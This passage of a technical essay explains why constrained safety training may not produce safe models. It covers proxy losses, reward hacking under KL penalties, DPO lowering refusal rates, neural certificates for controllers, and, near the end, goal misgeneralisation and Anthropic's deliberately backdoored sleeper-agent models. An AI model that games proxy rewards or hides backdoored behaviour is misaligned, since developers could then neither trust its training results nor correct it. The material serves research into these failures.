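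This correction doesn't work if the developer examines the failures and trains on them. Each new model could memorise refusals for the requests that the previous one got wrong, until one passes every trial without being safer on new requests. The test set has then become training data, so the developer needs a new test set.

Restarting the count after a failure causes a similar problem even with new requests. A model with a true harm rate of 0.001 passes a batch of 2,995 requests about once in 20 attempts, so a developer who keeps drawing batches will eventually get one with no failures. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) studies the related problem of estimating the probability of failure types that testing has not yet found, using bounds that remain valid however often the developer checks them during testing.

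Grading a large test also takes a lot of time. At ten seconds per answer, a person would need more than 8,000 hours to grade three million answers. A grading model could be much faster, but the bound would then apply to the rate of answers that the model labels harmful, which may differ from the true rate.

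## When the safety loss is not the safety requirement

A model can satisfy the constraint as written, on both training data and new data, and still behave in ways the developer meant to rule out. Premise 4 is that a low safety loss means the model behaves as the developer wanted. It can fail because a smooth loss replaces a count, because another trained model supplies the scores, or because an average hides individual harmful answers. The DPO loss can fall while the model becomes less likely to refuse.

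### A smooth loss in place of a count

Suppose the safety loss is the average of −ln p over ten dangerous requests, where p is the probability of a safe answer. Here are three possible models:

| Model | p on nine requests | p on the tenth | Average loss | Harm rate if software outputs the more probable answer | Harm rate if software draws at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0% | 10% |
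| B | 0.999 | 0.45 | 0.081 | 10% | 5.6% |
| C | 0.999 | 0.2 | 0.162 | 10% | 8.1% |

If the software always outputs the more probable answer, B has a lower loss than A but a higher harm rate. If it draws an answer at random, A has a lower loss than C but a higher harm rate.

When answers are drawn at random, limiting the loss to 0.001 keeps the harm rate within 0.001, as shown earlier, but is stricter than necessary. A model that is certain to answer one request in 2,000 harmfully and all others safely has an infinite loss, even though its harm rate of 0.0005 is within the limit.

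Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, point out that only the parameter step needs a slope. To update the multiplier, the algorithm just has to measure the true rate. Their proxy-Lagrangian method therefore uses two versions of the constraint. Let g be the true excess over the limit and g̃ a smooth quantity that is never smaller than g. With nonnegative weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1, the parameters descend on

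w₁ · L_task + w₂ · g̃

while w₂ rises when g is positive and falls when g is negative.

Their theorem assumes that, averaged over the run, the parameters do nearly as well on this weighted loss as the best fixed parameters. It also assumes that the weights come within ε of the best result possible with any fixed rule for swapping them. Then a model drawn at random from the run, with steps where w₁ was high more likely to be chosen, has an expected excess of at most ε/w̄₁, where w̄₁ is the average of w₁.

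This bound is weak when the harm limit is low. The theorem keeps w̄₁ away from zero only if some parameters satisfy the smooth constraint with slack, and a limit of 0.001 allows at most 0.001 of slack. If the slack is 0.0005 and the task loss varies between 0 and 1, the theorem guarantees that w̄₁ is at least about 0.0005. Guaranteeing an excess below 0.001 then requires ε of about 5 × 10⁻⁷. Because ε shrinks as 1/√T over T steps, reaching that value takes trillions of steps. The convergence proof also requires the task loss and g̃ to be convex, and Cotter and colleagues say that SGD has no guarantee on non-convex problems.

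The method did well in a small test in which the researchers trained linear models to predict high incomes from census data. In each of four groups, the model had to identify high earners at a rate at least 95% of the overall rate. Without constraints, the ratio for Black people was 81.6% on test data, and the model made errors on 14.2% of all records. Using the smooth constraint for both updates raised the ratio to 111%, far more than necessary, and the error rate to 15.5%. The proxy-Lagrangian method reached 94.9% with an error rate of 14.2%. It had met the limit on the training data, so the small shortfall is a failure of generalisation.

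Measuring the true rate is easy with census records, but for an assistant, people would have to label answers throughout training. Distinguishing a harm rate of 0.002 from 0.001 takes thousands of labels per update. Methods such as Safe RLHF use a trained cost model instead.

### Low average error, high regret

Suppose a language model gives one kind of answer once in every 10,000 responses. A scoring model rates this answer 1, although its true value is 0, and correctly rates all other answers 0.5. The scoring model's mean squared error on the language model's answers is only 0.0001. But further training to maximise the score makes the language model give the overrated answer every time, and the true value drops from 0.5 to 0.

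Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that a low average error cannot rule out such failures, whatever algorithm uses the scores. Their theorem has these premises:

- The prompt and the base model π_ref are fixed.
- The scoring model has a mean squared error of ε² on the base model's answers.
- The algorithm can sample answers and look up their scores and probabilities, but it never sees the true reward.
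- The benchmark is a better policy π*, whose coverage C is the average of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over its own answers. C is large when π* relies on answers that the base model rarely gives.

For any algorithm and any achievable coverage level C of at least 16, there are a true reward, a scoring model and a benchmark with coverage at most C for which the algorithm's regret, its shortfall in true reward, is at least

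¼ · √(C · ε²)

A policy that always gives a 1-in-10,000 answer has C = 10,000, so with ε² = 0.0001 the regret can be 0.25 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a worst case, and a particular scoring model's errors may occur where they do no damage.

Regularisation, which penalises drift from the base model, cannot beat this bound, but it can stop further optimisation from making things worse. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows how. If χ² is the trained policy's coverage minus 1, then

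true improvement ≥ scored improvement − √(χ² · ε²)

In the example, χ² is 9,999 and the score improves by 0.5, so the bound allows a true change of −0.5, which is what happens. Keeping χ² small makes the change in score a more reliable guide to the true change.

The usual KL penalty is a weaker safeguard. Under the ideal-policy formula, the overrated answer has a probability of 1.5% at β = 0.1 and 69% at β = 0.05, so halving β is enough to make the model give that answer most of the time. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how common extreme scoring errors are. If the errors are light-tailed, meaning extreme ones are rare enough, loosening the KL penalty can raise true usefulness without limit. If they are heavy-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high score while being no more useful than the base model.

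For instance, suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t², so that errors above a million occur once in 10¹² answers. A policy that gives such answers one time in 1,000, and otherwise answers as before, raises its average score by about 1,000 or more with a KL divergence of only about 0.02. Its χ² divergence is about a million, so a χ² penalty would prevent this. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they measured were consistent with light tails, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be.

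Later work has favoured χ² penalties. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) applies one to how often an agent takes each action in each situation, and proves that this can guarantee an improvement in the true reward. In its experiments, the χ² penalty tended to be less sensitive to its weight than a KL penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) maximises a lower bound on the true improvement. The bound is calculated from how strongly the proxy correlates with the true reward, so it is unreliable if that correlation figure is inaccurate.

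How far optimisation can safely go also depends on how much data the scoring model was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove in a simplified setting that, with M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K). They then trained scoring models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model as a stand-in for human preferences. The formula fitted their results with an R² between 97% and 99%. It implies that doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 more units of KL divergence. They measured average reward, so their results don't show how many harmful answers a given budget allows.

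### When learned costs are too low

Developers often judge a scoring model by how well it ranks pairs of answers, but a safety limit depends on the absolute scores. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that a scoring model can rank every pair correctly and still have an arbitrarily large squared error. Training with the most accurate reward model also didn't always raise the true reward most in the experiments in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025).

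*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) traces a safety failure to this problem. One collision often leads a robot into several more, so a few runs have very high costs. Suppose nine runs cost 10 each and one costs 200, and the average must not exceed 20. The true average is 29. A cost model that assigns 40 to the worst run still ranks all the runs correctly and classifies that run as unsafe, but it puts the average at 13, so training treats the violated constraint as satisfied.

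Their correction, called a dead zone, changes the loss on runs that people label unsafe. Let ĉ be the learned cost measured from the limit, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The standard loss for an unsafe run is −ln σ(ĉ), which the dead zone replaces with −ln σ(ĉ − δ). At ĉ = 0 and δ = 1, the upward push on the cost rises from 0.5 to 0.73. The table gives the true average costs after training on three simulated navigation tasks:

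| Task | Limit | Trained on true costs | Standard learned costs | With dead zone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | 20 | 20.70 | 26.97 | 18.50 |
| Push | 35 | 36.17 | 41.85 | 34.86 |
| Button | 40 | 38.25 | 50.78 | 37.51 |

The standard version, adapted from Safe RLHF, exceeded the limit on Goal by 35%, even though Li and colleagues report that training had satisfied the learned constraint. A δ of 0.1 was too small to fix the problem, and a δ of 2 made the robot too cautious. The algorithm therefore adjusts δ during training by comparing the predicted share of unsafe runs with the share that people label unsafe. The theory shows that a dead zone makes high learned costs more common, but it does not show that the learned costs match the true costs. The method also assumes that the labels contain no mistakes.

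### When safe answers pay for harmful ones

Even with a perfect cost model, a limit on average cost can permit harmful answers. Peng, Guo and colleagues call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). In their example, a model answers one prompt at a cost of −10 and another at a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero, but the second answer is unsafe because its cost is positive. Making the first answer more cautious, at a cost of −20, would allow a cost of 20 on the second.

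The remedy is to average only the positive part of each cost, max(0, c). The two answers then score 0 and 5, for an average of 2.5, and extra caution on the first prompt does not lower the average. The average can be zero only if every answer is safe. Rectified policy optimisation (RePO) adds this average to the loss with a weight that rises as long as training produces unsafe answers. The weight never falls, because the average cannot be negative. In practice the researchers cap the weight, so the method becomes a fixed linear penalty once the weight reaches the cap.

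| Training of Alpaca-7B | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |

Safe RLHF's average cost was far below a limit of zero, yet the same cost model classified more than 9% of its answers as unsafe. RePO reduced this to about 4% and got a higher helpfulness score. RePO was trained with this cost model, so the model's ratings may make the result look better than it is. GPT-4's ratings were much lower, perhaps partly because they covered other sets of prompts, but they favoured RePO by an even wider margin. The constraint covers only prompts in the data set, so a requirement for every possible input needs other methods.

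### When training on refusals reduces refusals

The DPO loss depends only on how much training increases the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the other answer. Suppose a model responds to a dangerous request with refusal A 40% of the time, refusal B 40% of the time and a harmful answer 20% of the time, and the training data contain a pair in which A is preferred to B. If training changes these figures to 10%, 0.1% and 89.9%, A becomes 100 times as likely as B. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.489, while the refusal rate falls from 80% to about 10%.

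In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of preferred answers. It is harmless if the probability moves to equally good answers. In one experiment, they trained a small language model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

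The cause is how a language model computes probabilities. It turns the text so far into a vector, h, and scores each possible next word by the inner product of h with that word's vector. A DPO step moves h in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. If the two words are similar, what they have in common cancels out, and the difference can point towards a word with the opposite meaning.

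In a one-dimensional example, let the vectors be −1 for "No", −1.5 for "Never" and 1 for "Yes", and start at h = 0, where all three words are equally likely. The difference between "No" and "Never" is 0.5, so training raises h. At h = 1, the probabilities are 0.11 for "No", 0.07 for "Never" and 0.82 for "Yes". "No" has become more likely relative to "Never", which lowers the loss, but "Yes" is now more likely than either.

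For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the model's internal vectors. The score is S⁺ · S⁻ − ‖S⁺‖², where S⁺ is the sum of these vectors over the preferred answer and S⁻ is the sum over the other answer. Higher scores mean more displacement. On two public preference data sets, this score predicted which groups of pairs would cause the most displacement, while simpler measures such as the number of edits between the answers did not.

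The team then used DPO to train two models solely to refuse dangerous requests. The models already refused most of these requests, so both answers were refusals in over 70% of the training pairs. On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell similarly on test prompts, so poor generalisation doesn't explain the drop.

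Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores made refusal rates rise instead of fall. Adding a loss term that rewards a higher probability for the preferred answer also prevented the fall, but raised refusal rates less.

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that training can keep lowering the loss by pushing the rejected answer's probability towards zero, whatever happens to the preferred answer's probability. According to *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the lost probability tends to go to answers that were already likely, so the starting model matters. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence used to derive DPO's loss. It proves a necessary condition for the replacement to resist displacement, and reports clearly less displacement in experiments. The proof does not show that the condition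 is sufficient, and it concerns the best possible solution rather than the path that training takes.

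## Requirements that must hold for every input

A limit on a harm rate allows a few failures, but some requirements allow none. For example, a drone's controller might have to avoid every obstacle from any possible starting position and speed. There are infinitely many starting states, but training computes the loss on only finitely many.

### From sampled points to every point

A requirement that must hold for every input x can be written as g(x) ≤ 0, where g depends on the trained model. Suppose the safety loss is the sum of max(0, g(x)) over the sampled inputs. If this loss is zero, then g(x) ≤ 0 at every sample, but g could still be positive at other inputs. For example, suppose each input is a single number, the samples are 0.02 apart, and g is −0.1 at each of them. If the slope of g can reach 100, g could be as high as 0.9 halfway between two samples.

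A proof therefore needs a limit on how fast g can change. Suppose g changes by at most L per unit of distance and is at most −m at every sample. (Training can aim for this margin by using max(0, g(x) + m) as the loss.) If an input x lies within m/L of a sample s, then

g(x) ≤ g(s) + L · ‖x − s‖ ≤ −m + L · (m/L) = 0

If the samples cover the whole region in this sense, the requirement holds everywhere.

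With L = 10 and m = 0.1, every input must lie within 0.01 of a sample. On the interval from 0 to 1, this takes 50 points, each covering a width of 0.02. On a unit cube in d dimensions, it takes 50ᵈ points if distance is measured as the largest difference in any coordinate.

| Dimensions | Points for m = 0.1 | Points for m = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 25 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 625 |
| 4 | 6.25 million | 390,625 |
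| 6 | about 16 billion | about 244 million |
| 12 | about 2 × 10²⁰ | about 6 × 10¹⁶ |

A larger margin reduces the number of points but rules out more models that satisfy the requirement.

The limit L is hard to compute for a neural network. Multiplying the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch distances gives a valid limit, but usually a very loose one. For five layers that can each stretch distances tenfold, this gives L = 100,000, even if g never changes nearly that fast. The steepest slope observed between samples is only a lower bound on L. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* that some earlier work on controllers assumed such a limit without computing it in practice.

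### Lyapunov and barrier certificates

A controller has to be safe over a whole trajectory, which may have no fixed end. A certificate is a function that reduces this requirement to a condition on single steps.

Suppose a system in state x moves to f(x, u) when the controller applies action u, and the target state is 0. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step that starts away from the target. For example, V(x) = x² is a Lyapunov function for the system f(x, u) = 1.2x + u with the controller u = −0.7x. The next state is 0.5x, so each step cuts V to a quarter of its value and the state approaches 0. Without control, each step would multiply V by 1.44. Because V never increases under this controller, a system that starts with V below 4 can never reach a state with V above 4.

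A barrier certificate B proves safety without requiring the system to approach a target. In a simple version, B is at most zero at every starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and never increases from one step to the next. The system therefore cannot get from a starting state to an unsafe one.

*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) uses a related certificate for systems with random disturbances. The certificate is never negative, is at most 1 at the starting states and at least b at the unsafe ones, and decreases on average until the system reaches its goal. Under these conditions, the probability of reaching the goal without entering an unsafe state is at least 1 − 1/b, which is 95% for b = 20.

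A neural certificate is a neural network trained to satisfy such conditions, often together with the controller. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) uses the following loss at each sampled state x, where x′ is the next state:

w · max(0, ρ · min(‖x‖, κ) − V(x)) + max(0, V(x′) − V(x) + δ)

The term with weight w penalises values of V that are too low away from the target, where ρ and κ set the minimum. The other term penalises transitions in which V falls by less than δ. For a barrier certificate, the loss adds max(0, B) at starting states, max(0, m − B) at unsafe states and max(0, B(x′) − B(x)) for transitions from x to x′. In both cases, zero loss establishes the conditions only at the training states.

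### Training on counterexamples

Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore alternate between training and searching for violations:

1. They train the controller to imitate a standard controller designed for a linear approximation of the system, then train V to fit that controller.
2. They train both networks together. Every ten passes, they start from random states, take gradient steps that increase V(x′) − V(x), and add any violations they find to the training data.
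3. They run a verifier, a program that tries to prove the decrease condition over the whole region.
4. If the proof fails, they add the verifier's counterexamples to the data and return to step 2.

The verifier divides the region into boxes and computes an upper bound on V(x′) − V(x) for each. In the example with next state 0.5x, this change is 0.25x² − x². For x between 1 and 2, 0.25x² is at most 1 and x² is at least 1, so bounding them separately gives an upper bound of 0, which doesn't prove a decrease. Splitting the box at 1.5 gives bounds of about −0.44 and −1.25, which prove a decrease in both halves. Like the covering argument, this method needs many small boxes where the margin is thin, but can use large ones elsewhere.

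Splitting never works for a box that contains the target, because V doesn't change at the target. Ledesma Martin and Pauli leave a small neighbourhood of the target out of the verification, so their proof shows, under suitable conditions, that the system gets close to the target, but not that it converges to it.

They tested the method on a simulated inverted pendulum, whose state consists of its angle and angular velocity. Their best type of network passed verification in all five runs and took about four minutes per run on average, including the time to enlarge the certified region after training. Another type passed in four of five runs within the 15-minute limit. The certificates had about 340 parameters and the controllers had 177. On a path-tracking task, a simple quadratic formula for V gave a larger certified region after enlargement than any of the neural certificates.

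### The cost of more dimensions

Removing counterexamples doesn't necessarily make the verifier's bounds tight. Shi and colleagues train directly on these bounds and split difficult boxes during training. For a drone moving in a vertical plane, this cut verification time from 1.1 hours with an earlier counterexample method to 49 seconds. The verifier proved stability for every system they trained:

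| System | Dimensions | Boxes at end of training | Training time | Verification time | Share of region certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum with weak motor | 2 | 2.3 million | 11 minutes | 2.2 seconds | 79% |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 3.8 million | 49 minutes | 2.7 seconds | 8% |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 29 million | 1.5 hours | 49 seconds | 1% |
| Same drone, state estimated from sensors | 8 | 20 million | 2 hours | 0.8 hours | 0.1% |

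The last column gives the volume of the certified region as a fraction of the volume of the region examined. Part of the fall in this fraction is geometric, since even a ball that touches every side of a cube fills only 8% of it in six dimensions and 1.6% in eight. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only low-dimensional systems and that verification may fail when the dimension is too large.

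Kong and colleagues also build their loss from bounds over boxes, so zero loss proves that the certificate is valid everywhere in the region. For one family of systems, this took 607 boxes and 14 seconds in two dimensions, but 342,208 boxes and about 32 hours in five. In ten dimensions, they used random samples, which give only a statistical guarantee.

*Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (2026) reports a similar decline for FOSSIL 2.0, a program that trains neural barrier certificates and checks them with a logic solver. FOSSIL 2.0 succeeded on 95.2% of two-dimensional test systems, 41.7% of four-dimensional ones and 24.3% of five-dimensional ones.

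Even a complete proof applies only to the equations given to the verifier. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) approximated a drone's equations of motion with a neural network and trained a controller on the approximation. The Lyapunov function always decreased in simulations with the approximate equations, but it sometimes increased with the original ones.

### Adversarial training

Image classifiers have to meet a similar requirement if small changes to an image must never alter the label. Adversarial training searches for the change that raises the loss most and trains on the altered image:

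minimise the average over images x of max ℓ(θ; x + η), over all changes η with ‖η‖ ≤ ε

The worst loss is below a given level only if the loss is below that level for every permitted change to the input. The problem is called semi-infinite because it has finitely many parameters but infinitely many constraints. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021) use duality in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* to prove that it is equivalent to a statistical problem over distributions of changes. The two are equivalent because the worst loss equals the highest average loss that any distribution of changes can produce. A developer can therefore sample changes from a distribution that favours high losses instead of searching for the single worst change.

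The highest loss a search finds is a lower bound on the true maximum, while a proof needs an upper bound. Suppose g is −0.1 between 0 and 1, except in a spike 0.001 wide that reaches 0.5. The slope is zero outside the spike, so a gradient search finds the spike only if it starts inside. A search with 1,000 random starts misses it about 37% of the time. The covering argument would need 6,000 evenly spaced points here, because the sides of the spike have a slope of 1,200.

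*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the type of check matters for controllers trained to balance a pole on a cart. Before the controllers were trained on counterexamples, every sampled trajectory in all five runs reached the target, but every certificate failed both a gradient search and formal verification. After this training, all five runs passed all three checks, although one formal verification took about 21 hours.

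For a drone with a 12-dimensional state, longer searches often found new counterexamples to the certificate even after extended training, yet more than a million sampled trajectories reached the target. A counterexample invalidates the certificate, but the controller may still work from that state.

A barrier function that meets its condition on nearly all states can still allow collisions. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) describes one for a simulated drone that met its condition on at least 99.1% of the range of states checked. With no extra check on each action, 5 of 576 flights ended in a collision. With the extra check and an emergency brake, none did.

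### Building the constraint into the model

Some constraints can hold by construction, whatever the parameters are. Ledesma Martin and Pauli do this for part of the Lyapunov conditions. If h is any neural network with a single output, then

V(x) = max(0, h(x) − h(0)) + ε‖x‖₁

is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. Only the decrease condition still needs a proof.

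A projection layer replaces each forbidden model output with a permitted one, usually the nearest. If a motor accepts forces between −1 and 1, the layer turns a raw output of 5 into 1. Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2024) write in *Dual Lagrangian Learning for Conic Optimization* that only a handful of methods guarantee permitted outputs, and only for convex constraints.

Projection can also take a lot of computation, because a general layer solves an optimisation problem for every output and computes gradients through the solution. Tanneau and Van Hentenryck avoid this for several common types of constraint by deriving explicit formulas. Projection onto the nearest point can also remove the training signal. In the motor example, raw outputs of 5 and 4.9 both become 1, so the gradient is zero.

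A limit on each output may also fail to keep the system safe over time. A car can obey its braking limit at every step and still hit a wall if it starts braking too late. To prevent this, the developer needs a set of safe actions for each state, and finding these sets requires something like a barrier certificate.

Cao and Borrelli (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, start from a controller already known to be safe and add a neural network's output to its actions. The network's last layer starts at zero, so the combined controller is safe before training. Let g(θ) now be the worst violation over all relevant states, with g(θ) ≤ 0 meaning safe. Training permits a parameter change d only if

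g(θ) + ∇g(θ) · d + (L/2) · ‖d‖² ≤ 0

where L is now the smoothness constant of g. By the descent lemma, the left side is an upper bound on g(θ + d), so each permitted step leads from one safe controller to another. The cost is slower learning near the limit. If g is −0.1, L is 10 and a step raises g at a rate of 1, the step can be at most about 0.073 long.

In practice, Cao and Borrelli estimate L from observed slopes and raise it when the estimate proves too low. They replace "all relevant states" with a 50 × 50 grid and say they certify safety with respect to that grid. In their control task, each coordinate runs from −15 to 15, so a state can be about 0.3 from the nearest grid point in each coordinate. If the violation could change by 10 per unit of distance, the covering argument would require a margin of about 3 at every grid point.

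In tests of the method, a controller that learned from a deliberately harmful example still stabilised the system wherever the original controller did. In a separate curve-fitting task, the method kept the output within a limit of 1.4 at all 64 points checked, while penalising violations did not. The comparison shown used a penalty weight of 1, and a larger weight might have worked.

### Why language is harder

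All these methods need a formula for the requirement. A range of angles can define a pendulum's unsafe states, but harm has no such formula. *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats harmlessness as an uncertain constraint. It uses a classifier and labelled examples to estimate the probability that an answer is harmful, and requires this probability to stay below a chosen threshold. Even under the assumptions of the paper's proof, the result is a statistical bound that allows exceptions.

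A developer could instead try to prove that a classifier's harm score stays low for every prompt. Such a proof would cover only what the classifier measures. The covering argument would help little in finding one, because there are more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ prompts of up to 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, and changing a single word can turn a harmless request into a dangerous one.

Some narrow rules about text can be stated exactly. For example, software can prevent a model from ever producing a particular sentence by blocking its last word whenever the model has written the rest. But the model can still give the same information in different words.

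## Safe and unsafe models with the same training loss

A valid certificate proves that a controller is safe in every state the certificate covers, regardless of how the controller was trained. Most models have no such proof, and the developer knows only how the model behaves on the inputs tried so far. In place of a proof, Premise 5 assumes that training selects a safe model from all those that do equally well on these inputs.

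### Two rules that fit the same data

Of the two assistants described earlier, one refuses requests because they are dangerous and the other because they share a phrasing. If that phrasing is the opening "How do I", each request has two yes-or-no features: whether it is dangerous and whether it opens that way. These features always coincide in the training data, so both rules have zero training loss.

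The number of rules that fit the training data grows quickly with the number of cases the data leave out. Ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 kinds of request. If the training data cover 1,000 of them, a rule can either answer or refuse each of the other 24, so 2²⁴ rules, about 17 million, fit the data perfectly. If 12 of the 24 are dangerous, only one in 4,096 of these rules refuses all 12.

Training doesn't draw a rule at random, though, and its preferences can make things worse. Let the assistant refuse when the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive. Here x₁ is 1 for dangerous requests and −1 for harmless ones, while x₂ is 3 for requests that begin with "How do I" and −3 for the rest. The phrasing feature has larger values because wording is easier to detect than danger. With target scores of 1 and −1, the squared loss on either kind of training request is

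(w₁ + 3w₂ − 1)²

The loss is zero everywhere on the line w₁ + 3w₂ = 1, including at (1, 0), where the score depends only on danger. Gradient descent from (0, 0) always moves in the direction (1, 3), so it ends at (0.1, 0.3). With those weights, a dangerous request with a different opening scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and the assistant answers it. Adding such requests to the training data, with a target of 1, would leave (1, 0) as the only point with zero loss.

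In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a platform video game in which the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so seeking the coin and running to the end earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ignored it and ran to the end as skilfully as before. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one training rewarded. Placing the coin at a random position in a small share of the training levels made the failure less common.

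In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to misbehave when the prompt contained a certain cue and to act normally otherwise. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training did not reliably remove this backdoor, and adversarial training taught some models to recognise the cue more precisely. Without the cue, a backdoored model and a clean one can have the same loss, so safety training on prompts that lack it has nothing to correct. The researchers inserted the backdoor on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would create one.

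Later work was more encouraging. Anthropic researchers found that a simple classifier could usually detect from the models' internal activations when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Price and colleagues found that ordinary safety fine-tuning worked better against backdoors triggered by news from after the model's training cutoff than against those with simpler triggers. These backdoors were artificial too, and a naturally occurring one might be harder to detect or remove.

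### A loss with only one minimum

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a Predictor, a network that assigns probabilities to statements in natural language. Its target is the Bayesian posterior Pₙ, the probabilities that result from updating a set of prior beliefs on n records. They require the training loss J to be zero only if the Predictor gives the posterior probability for every query in a large fixed family, so two Predictors that disagree about any of those queries cannot both have zero loss. For the assistant, this would be like having the correct response to every possible request.

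The paper sets this as a requirement but doesn't provide a finished algorithm that meets it. Exact posteriors are generally impossible to compute, so real training would stop somewhere above zero.

Most of the records state only that someone said something. A Flat Earth website's claim enters the data as a statement made by that website, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. The aim is to train it on what is true instead of on what people would write, because imitating people could mean imitating their goals too.

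Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that the loss, the updates and the choice of which saved model to keep must not depend on what happens when people use the Predictor's answers. The Predictor can still answer questions about consequences. Formally, training must treat futures alike if the past and the prior beliefs give no reason to distinguish them.

The paper illustrates this symmetry with a number that moves randomly left or right and whose next move depends partly on the published prediction. A Predictor with the symmetry cannot steer the number towards 5 from both sides, because that would favour 5 over −5. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it could still steer the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image.

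Finally, a guardrail uses the Predictor's harm estimates to decide which answers to release. It withholds any answer that would raise the log-odds of a specified harmful event, ln(p/(1−p)), by a threshold α or more. Doubling a probability of 0.001, for example, raises the log-odds by about 0.69. A Predictor counts as dangerous if its guarded answers raise the log-odds of the event by more than a second threshold, A_safe, over the whole deployment. The definition uses the posterior Pₙ to measure this rise, so a hazard that the data don't reveal doesn't count.

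At the exact minimum of J, the Predictor equals Pₙ. Even then, it is safe only if its guarded answers also stay within A_safe, because many individually acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable risk.

### The bound C_bad · R_shell

Above zero loss, many different Predictors have the same loss, and some of them may be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues bound the probability that training produces one of these. They sort Predictors into narrow bands by loss and define two numbers:

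- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band, when the networks have random starting parameters and no training.
- C_bad is a limit on the factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within any band, at any step.

After any amount of training, the dangerous fraction in each band is therefore at most C_bad · R_shell. Averaging over the bands gives

P(dangerous) = Σ P(dangerous | band) · P(band) ≤ C_bad · R_shell

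because the probabilities of the bands add up to 1. If at most one untrained Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies that fraction by at most 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million at every step. If training could multiply it by a billion, the bound would be 1 and would guarantee nothing.

This proof is complete, but the paper argues, but does not prove, that the two factors are small. It argues that R_shell is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In one example, a chatbot seriously harms the mental health of 100 users, which takes 100 wrong safety judgements per user. If a Predictor made each of these 10,000 errors independently with probability 0.01, the probability of making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues say that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't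 assume independence.

Errors are unlikely to be independent in a neural network, because its parameters affect many answers at once. If one network in 1,000 underestimates harm in all its answers, all 10,000 errors can occur together, and the dangerous fraction could be as high as 0.001. The paper argues that errors this broad would usually put a Predictor in a different loss band. However, R_shell is the largest fraction over all bands, so a single band full of dangerous Predictors makes it large, even if training never ends there. A refined bound in the appendix avoids this problem by weighting each band by the probability that training is in it.

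The appendix also makes the argument from rarity more precise. In the simplest case, it treats a Predictor's errors as a vector with a random direction in d dimensions, m of which matter for the harm. With d = 10,000 and m = 100, on average 1% of the vector's squared length lies in those m dimensions. If a Predictor is dangerous only when that share is at least 50%, the fraction of dangerous Predictors is below 10⁻³⁵⁰⁰. If 2% is enough, the bound is about three in a billion, and if 1% is enough, there is no useful bound. Bengio and colleagues concede that the fraction may be much larger if harmful errors lie in directions that hardly affect the loss.

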